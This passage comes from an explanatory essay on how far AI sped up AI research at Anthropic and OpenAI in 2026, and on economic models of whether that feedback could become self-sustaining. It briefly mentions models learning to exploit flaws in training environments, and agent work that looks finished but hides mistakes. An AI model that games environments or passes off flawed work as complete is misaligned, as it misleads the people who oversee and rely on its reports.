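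Even the lower figures may be too high. The typical respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the trial in which AI slowed developers down. These were mostly different people doing different work, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people's claims of gains of ten times or more. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value.

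METR would like the AI companies to survey their own staff in this way, and to ask managers about the value of the work instead of asking developers how much faster they feel.

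## 2026: How much of AI research AI now does

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of their own research AI does. The figures cover lines of code, hours that AI agents run, tasks that agents complete, and how much faster staff feel they work. Bootstrapping depends on the pace at which the models improve, which these figures don't measure. METR estimated that pace at Anthropic in the autumn, but most of its evidence is not public.

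### Counting code

Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the amount of code its engineers merged, or added to the company's shared programs, stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to copy and paste. It climbed faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May.

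Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Engineers with AI also write code they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an engineer used to write one program a day and always chose the most valuable one, worth 100. If the next best is worth 50, the one after that 33, and so on (100 divided by the program's rank), then eight programs are worth 272, which is only 2.7 times the value for eight times as much code.

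Anthropic also tracks how much its models can speed up a training program in a fixed test. The speedup rose from about 3 times with an earlier Claude model to about 52 times with a later one. This score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so it is better evidence of skill than a count of lines of code. But a program that can be sped up 52 times must have been very inefficient, and the programs that train Claude presumably are not. When AlphaEvolve improved a program that Google was already using to train Gemini, it saved 1 percent of the training run.

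### Early checks from outside

Anthropic had also surveyed its staff about how they used Claude and cited the answers in a risk report in February. METR (2026) reviewed the part of that report on AI research and judged in May that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

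METR also made the more basic objection that the report's argument did not account for the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate research fully. A company can correctly report that Claude cannot replace a researcher even if Claude already makes the company's researchers much faster.

In July, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which tested something closer to replacing human researchers. They gave AI agents two research questions from human researchers' unpublished work. The agents did the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done that work rejected both of the resulting papers. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the outcome fits the earlier tests, in which agents did well at work that a computer could check and badly at work that needed an expert's judgment.

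### The work that Claude "leads"

In September, Anthropic tried to measure all of its AI research and development, and announced that Claude had "led" 26 percent of it in August. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). All the tasks that Anthropic measured had some human involvement.

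Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Models may overrate work that looks finished, or miss the same faults as the models that did the work. The figure also cannot be turned directly into a speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that it does not lead. It could be lower if supervising Claude takes a lot of time, or if the people it frees have to wait for experiments to finish.

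*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August report in which Anthropic estimated the overall speedup from AI. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as significant but less than a doubling. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a speedup of more than two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

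METR has a point, since an estimate this uncertain cannot separate 1.97 from 2. Anthropic made much the same distinction in September in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing its tests of the model. Anthropic reported there that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz's long commentary on METR's later findings, says the card nevertheless put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. Someone who read only that there was no doubling might have thought AI had sped up progress very little.

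### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI had aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, it announced that by its own measurements it had done so. By "intern" it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

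Much of the evidence concerns how heavily OpenAI's staff use agents. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. These figures count the time agents spend running, whether or not they make progress.

OpenAI also found that each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since its records began in January 2025. But its computing power had also grown a lot over that period, so the increase does not show how much the agents contributed.

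How often OpenAI's researchers ask colleagues for help may be more telling. Several teams there held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers also posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. People don't stop asking colleagues for help to impress anyone, so this is fairly good evidence that agents had taken over some real work.

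OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research that the research organisation Epoch AI had defined: deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. Agents produced more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. That fraction is hard to interpret because OpenAI measured output by length, and the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines while a decision to abandon it takes one sentence.

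The company also used an AI agent to judge whether other agents had done what researchers asked, and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. The claim about the intern is consistent with this only because the definition includes human direction, so it is little evidence of what would happen without people.

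### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that a METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power, staffing and unreleased models. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measurement uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic calculates the index for its own models, including unreleased ones. METR found that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

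Other ways of doing the calculation give different answers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists several in its summary of the study.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
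| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The range matters more than the middle figure, because at 1.1 almost nothing has changed, while at 2.9 the company is making almost three years of progress a year.

METR tentatively estimates that the use of AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic may well have used more compute every year, but steady growth in compute would not explain why progress sped up.

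If progress runs at 1.9 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), somewhat short of a doubling. The margin of error easily includes a doubling, so METR and the Opus 5.5 system card do not clearly contradict each other.

The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more capable, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already, based on the policy and her colleagues' findings.

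### How far to trust the doubling

Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and defended the redactions by saying the details could show other companies how to go faster.

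His reason is sensible, but it means that the public has to rely on METR's judgment. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz says its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. People trying to confirm a belief would more likely have reported something close to their own forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows these questions, had also expected a modest effect, with AI speeding up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

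A more serious doubt concerns the baseline. METR compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Epoch AI tracks the best publicly available models from all companies. It finds that the top score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. METR's baseline includes at least six months before anyone had released a reasoning model, so some of Anthropic's acceleration could come from a one-time move to a better kind of model rather than a continuing feedback loop.

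Epoch AI's straight line is also a challenge to the idea that AI is speeding up AI research everywhere, since that should eventually bend the line upwards. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* identifies three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Their effect would appear in public data last.

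That answer is reasonable, but we can test it over time. If the three models are as good as their scores suggest, Anthropic or its rivals will release models of that quality, and Epoch AI's line will become steeper. A few scores are not enough to tell whether the line has become steeper. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o1-mini, the first model in its series, is 5 points wide, which is more than four months of progress at 14 points a year.

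The index also measures performance on well-defined tasks with easily verified answers, where reinforcement learning improves models most readily. METR notes that the index might therefore exaggerate how much the models have improved. It also provides very little evidence about whether models are getting better at choosing research directions.

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, double their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort. In METR's own survey earlier in the year, technical workers gave a median estimate of working three times as fast with AI, and reported smaller gains in the value of their work.

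Yet the employees and the index could both be right. Suppose that AI makes people 12 times as fast at 46 percent of the work and makes no difference to the rest. The whole would then go

1 / (0.54 + 0.46/12) = 1.7

times as fast. People naturally think of the work in which they notice AI most, and the remaining work still takes as long as it did before.

### Which tasks agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* report of 18 November, an update to the September post, estimates how often agents complete tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

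The effect on a researcher's time depends on what happens when an agent fails. Suppose that a person needs three hours for a task and half an hour to check an agent's attempt, and has to do the whole task after a failure. At a 23 percent success rate, the average time per task is

0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.81 hours,

which is hardly worth the trouble. At 46 percent it is 2.12 hours, or 1.4 times as fast as working without AI. Doubling the success rate has multiplied the time saved by more than four. The same sum explains how agents can seem useless for some time and then become useful rather quickly, though their success rate has risen steadily. It also depends heavily on the cost of checking. If the check took an hour and a half, agents would still be a waste of time at 46 percent.

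TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of human correction.

Success also varied greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on the report.

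| Task | Agents' success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

An agent monitoring a training run looks for known signs of trouble, and a person can usually tell soon whether it was right. Building an environment is harder to get right, because a flaw may appear only after a model has learned to exploit it. OpenAI calls this unevenness between tasks a "jagged frontier". The lower figures for building environments are a problem for full automation in particular, because environments provide the practice and checks that the next model learns from.

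The averages also depend on what researchers choose to delegate, as OpenAI warns. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were writing code for running models, agents would succeed at 52 percent of them. If researchers learned to give the agents four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68 percent without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI observed in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which should have lowered the success rate. The agents have very probably improved, but it is uncertain by how much.

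Spending on agents rose much faster than their success rates. The amounts below are what a day's use would cost an outside customer.

| | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

By October each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May. The dollar amounts are calculated at list prices, which OpenAI does not pay, so they overstate its costs. They still suggest that researchers think the agents are worth using. But researchers do not pay for the agents themselves, so they may run sixteen on the chance that one finds something.

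### Who had the ideas

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central and said models had helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

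These are recollections from a small number of people, and it is hard to divide credit for an idea even between two humans. The change between the two models is still interesting because it happened in pretraining, where a single good idea can make the entire next model cheaper or better. McCandlish gave a similar account of Anthropic. He summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

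OpenAI's researchers thought they were still better than the agents at telling which ideas deserve attention, and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They complained that agents lacked "research taste" and produced low-quality work that needed careful review before anyone used it at scale. One pretraining researcher agreed that he was the better judge of ideas, but had no confidence this would last.

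Taste here means the ability to reject bad proposals before testing them. Suppose that a laboratory can afford ten large experiments a month and that one proposal in fifty would work. If it picks at random, it finds a success every five months on average. If a researcher can reject four fifths of the bad proposals without losing any good ones, about one in eleven of the remaining proposals would work, and the laboratory finds nearly one success a month. An agent that writes ten times as many proposals of the same quality as before adds nothing, because the laboratory can still run only ten a month. This is Ashby's point about genius, except that each test now costs a great deal of money.

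### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) defines two thresholds for AI self-improvement that call for stronger safeguards. A model is High if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either an agent that is better than human research scientists or several months in which improvements as large as the one from its model o1 to its successor o3 take a fifth as long as they did in 2024.

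OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to the card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold, but its companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, does not. Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released outside the company.

OpenAI's November report includes a poll that closely follows the definition of High. The company asked 28 researchers whether they would rather work with its latest internal model, or with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. Twenty-seven chose the latest model. A preference is weaker evidence than a comparison of finished work, and the previous year's trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed. The researchers might also have chosen the model because it is always available and needs no managing. But the vote was very lopsided,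 and the engineer was a serious alternative.

The High threshold is about help with research, and a model could reach it without producing a good research idea. The Critical threshold is close to what Hyperdimensional calls strong recursion, and it requires progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company progressing at two, three or four times its 2024 pace, with people still directing the work, would not meet it. METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility in its February report. AI could therefore be contributing a great deal to research even if the Critical threshold has not been crossed.

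### From faster tasks to faster progress

A new idea improves a model only after researchers have designed it, written tests for it, built the software to try it at scale, caught the bugs and fitted it into the main training run. OpenAI points out that a failure at any stage can hold up the whole process. As agents take over the easier stages, the remaining ones occupy more of the researchers' time and determine how fast the work goes.

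Agents cannot supply computing power, and an episode at OpenAI suggests how scarce it is. On 7 August the company restricted work with Astra because of early evidence that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the share of its reinforcement-learning chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The number working on other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. When a laboratory already has more experiments than chips, agents that propose and write more mainly lengthen the queue. They can help by reducing the computing power each experiment needs or by choosing better experiments.

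Another OpenAI survey offers a way to estimate the agents' value once compute is taken into account. The company asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute.

Suppose that research output depends on labour L and compute C in a way economists often assume,

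output = L^a × C^(1−a),

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how much labour matters. Suppose also that agents multiply the work each person does by u. The answers then imply two things:

1. A team with agents and 60 percent of its people does as well as the full team without agents. So 0.6 × u = 1, and u is 1.67.
2. A team with agents and 70 percent of its compute does as well as the full team without agents. So 1.67^a × 0.7^(1−a) = 1, which gives a value for a of about 0.41.

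With its full staff and compute, a team would produce about 1.23 times (1.67^0.41) as much with agents as without them. By this estimate, the people who spend thousands of dollars a day on agents value them as if they made research about a quarter faster.

The exact figure deserves little weight, because the formula is a convenience, the two medians may come from different people, and the staff were guessing about a hypothetical trade. The answers may also understate how useful agents are, since a team that lost 40 percent of its members would lose knowledge that agents could not replace. But the gap between 1.23 and the twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff reported is still informative. People tend to give a large number when asked how much faster they work, but the implied gain is much smaller when they have to weigh the same tools against colleagues and computers.

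OpenAI's own measure of results also shows a modest gain. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year covers a longer period, from late 2024, and uses a different mix of tests. If the two scales were comparable, OpenAI would be improving its models about 17 percent faster than the general trend, but a difference that small could easily come from the choice of tests. During roughly the same months, the success rate of OpenAI's agents on short research tasks doubled, and the time they spent running grew elevenfold.

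## 2017 to 2026: When the feedback would sustain itself

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were doing much of the work of building the next AI, but progress would sustain itself only if their help also grew faster than new ideas got harder to find. Bostrom and Thorstad disagreed about whether it would, and they had little quantitative evidence.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chan and colleagues note that farming and drug development have also needed many more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. A fixed number of AIs doing research would presumably make slower progress over time, as a fixed number of people would.

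### Adding AI to a model of research

The economist Charles Jones published the usual model of this problem in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

- A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. For AI, A usually means software efficiency, or how much a system can do with a given amount of compute.
- L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is.
- λ describes what happens when more people work at once. It is normally at most 1, because people duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
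- β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage by which the same team can improve it in a year.

If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows. Steady growth requires a growing team, with technology doubling λ/β times each time the team doubles.

This ratio can be high even when ideas are getting much harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times by Bloom's figures, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. If chips had been able to replace the people who designed them, rising difficulty alone would not have stopped progress from speeding up.

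Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones added automation in 2017. In their approach, work consists of many tasks, and machines can do some of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI research. Suppose that AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute for them. A team of L people can then do at most the work of

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

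people. Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes how far extra work on one task can make up for missing work on another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, and automating 90 percent of the tasks makes the team at most 10 times as productive. At σ = 0.5 the limit is 100 times, and at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 it is about 370 times. But there is always a limit as long as people have to do a fixed share of the work, which is why Aghion and his colleagues put so much emphasis on full automation.

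In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built a model in which the share of work that is automated rises with effective compute, the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As AI improves, it does more of the research on hardware and software, so progress can accelerate well before all the work is automated.

The simplest case is full automation with a fixed amount of compute, K. Doubling software efficiency then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The number of researchers becomes K × A, and Jones's equation becomes

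dA/dt = δ × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Progress now speeds up if λ is greater than β. In other words λ/β, which economists call r, has to be greater than 1.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, because higher efficiency adds more researchers without making any of them more intelligent. Tadepalli similarly objects that the equation implies enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

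### Whether each doubling pays for the next

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson turned the condition on r into a practical test. They asked whether software's efficiency more than doubles each time the research put into it doubles. If it does, the resulting larger AI workforce can do more than the extra research needed for the next doubling. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought's summary of their report, software in several fields has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. They estimated that r was between 1 and 4.

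Tadepalli compares this range with estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and adds one of his own. The table's last column, which is not in any of these papers, shows how long software would take to improve about a thousandfold (ten doublings) after full automation if nothing else slowed it. The calculation assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues treat as the current pace.

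| Estimate | Field | r | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 | 45 to 11 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 16 months |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 26 months |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | 28 months |
| Tadepalli | Language models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 37 months |
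| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 93 months |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values below 1. If software efficiency only triples each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and every duration in the table is about 1.7 times as long.

Chan and colleagues make a similar calculation from Ho and Whitfill's estimates and find that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. Their average value for λ is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. This is hard to believe, because researchers in the field duplicate each other's work. If λ were 1 and the ratio r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold speed would take about 23 months.

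They also explain why r is so uncertain. Ho and Whitfill counted as a field's researchers only people who had published papers in it, which leaves out contributors from neighbouring fields. The estimates come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the apparent progress in software may have come from hardware. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which could make r too low.

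Even if r was below 1, full automation would cause a large initial jump in the speed of progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 for a day of research. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. If they replaced 2,000 people and λ was 0.5, progress would become 100 times as fast. It would then gradually slow down if r was below 1. In practice, the AI researchers would probably run short of chips for their experiments long before progress reached that speed.

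### The condition for partial automation

Eth and Davidson's test applies once AI does all the research, so it doesn't show whether the feedback can sustain itself while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues offer a condition for this case. It multiplies three elasticities, each the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

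More efficient algorithms make the next model more capable, a more capable model adds to the research effort, and more research effort improves the algorithms again. If a 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further gain of more than 1 percent after one pass through this loop, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

They fill in the terms as follows:

1. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
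2. Hardly any evidence exists on how much research effort rises with capability, so they leave this term open and work out how large it would have to be.
3. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Comparisons of models trained with different amounts of compute give a response of about 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2).

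The second term therefore has to exceed 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of that came from the 16 points, each point added

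ln 4 / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9 percent. The product of the three terms is then 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

### How firm the verdict is

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation, and the result changes easily. The variations below, which are not in their paper, put different values into the same formula.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain observed per ECI point | Condition met? |
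|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 15% | 9% | No |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | No |
| Staff are four times as productive, but labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% | No |
| The whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 points | 15% | 17% | Yes |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 9% | No |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | Yes |
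| Tenfold efficiency growth, and staff twice as productive | 7% | 4% | No |

Cunningham and colleagues give good reasons to lower the observed fourfold gain. They think the figure is very likely too high, and they point out that labour is only part of research. One estimate they cite attributes about a third of the cost of developing a model to researchers' salaries. The rest goes mostly on chips, which don't run faster when engineers work faster.

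The best reason to raise the estimate is that 9 percent is an average over more than a year. Early coding tools helped only a little and later ones helped a lot, so the most recent points may have added much more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the response to be rising. An average like this could stay below the threshold for some time after the feedback had become strong enough to sustain itself.

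Tenfold annual growth in efficiency would be enough by itself to reverse the conclusion. That figure is Anson Ho's estimate, which covers every stage of training, but it is hard to reconcile with a response of 6.5. At that response, the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute should add 9 to 10 ECI points a year, and tenfold growth in efficiency should add another 15. The total would be 24 to 25 points a year, but Epoch AI measures a rise of only 14. Threefold growth in efficiency would add 7 points, for a total of 16 to 17, which is much closer to the measured rise.

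If efficiency grows tenfold a year, capability must respond less strongly to it than Cunningham and colleagues assume. A response of about 3.7 would match Epoch AI's 14 points, but it would raise the gain needed from 7 percent to 13 percent, above the observed 9 percent. The observed gain would then be enough only if training compute had almost stopped growing. That is unlikely, but figures on training compute since 2024 are too poor to rule it out.

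The feedback was probably still too weak to sustain itself when Cunningham and colleagues made their calculation, using models from the first half of 2026. METR's later finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is consistent with this, because the company was also adding staff and chips. Feedback can speed up progress considerably and still be too weak to keep it accelerating if staff and chips stop growing.

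*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes the same distinction using a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If each gain in AI leads to more than one further gain of the same size, the effects grow; otherwise they die away. Spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't necessarily change this number.

Burtsev also shows that several companies could pass the threshold together even if none passes it alone. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to 0.7 of a further gain at the same company and 0.4 at the other, which copies the idea. The total is 1.1, so the gains keep growing. Someone who bases the calculation on one company's staff could miss this.

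### Experiments need chips

All these estimates assume that AI researchers can use their extra labour well, but testing twice as many improvements takes twice as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how easily labour can replace the compute used for experiments.

The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and chips, which is like the one for tasks. If it is above 1, more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully, and the condition r > 1 still applies. If it is below 1, a fixed number of chips caps useful research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because if ideas did get easier to find,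 people could have set off an explosion without AI.

They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and the companies bought much more compute per employee. On a simple reading, compute replaces labour quite easily, with an elasticity of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many experiments it could support at the size of the company's largest models. As those models grew, each experiment needed more compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments contributes nothing.

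Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, as they acknowledge, and may have produced much of the second result. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of compute another way.

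Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for ten experiments at full size and then doubles the efficiency of its software. It can now run twenty experiments on models as capable as its old ones, or ten on models that use the new algorithms fully. The reply works if researchers can still learn what they need from models as capable as the old ones. If they have to test every new generation at its own full size, the laboratory can still run only ten experiments.

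So a lot depends on how much researchers can learn from small models. They already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and AI could help them do this better. If people needed models a hundredth of the usual size to extrapolate from, and an AI learned to do it with models a thousandth of the usual size, its company could in effect run ten times as many experiments.

Training runs also take time, and adding researchers doesn't shorten them much. If each gain leads to another one 1.5 times as large, but only after a three-month run has produced the next model, the gains grow about fivefold a year (1.5^4), however quickly the researchers work between runs. Ord shows that AI capability could rise towards infinity in a finite time only if the time between generations shrank towards zero. Companies can improve a finished model instead of training a new one, or use more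 efficient methods to shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much time either can save.

### Improvements that need scale or data

Some algorithms are much better than others only for training very large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining older designs with and without certain innovations. The transformer, for example, gives large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small ones with little. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach's team estimated progress in pretraining at about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones.

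Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability C depends on algorithms A and training compute T as follows:

C = min(A, T) × T.

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because the company lacks the compute to benefit from the better algorithm. If the company also raises T to 1,000, capability reaches a million. A historian who saw only the start and end might credit the algorithm with a tenfold improvement, but automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have gained nothing from finding it.

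In a world like this, past progress would be a poor guide to what AI could achieve without more hardware. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, each ECI point would have to raise research effort by 42 percent.

But companies may have found algorithms that suit large models because they wanted to build large models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for different improvements, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Both explanations fit Gundlach's results. An experiment in which AI researchers had to improve small models for a year without any more compute would help distinguish between the two explanations.

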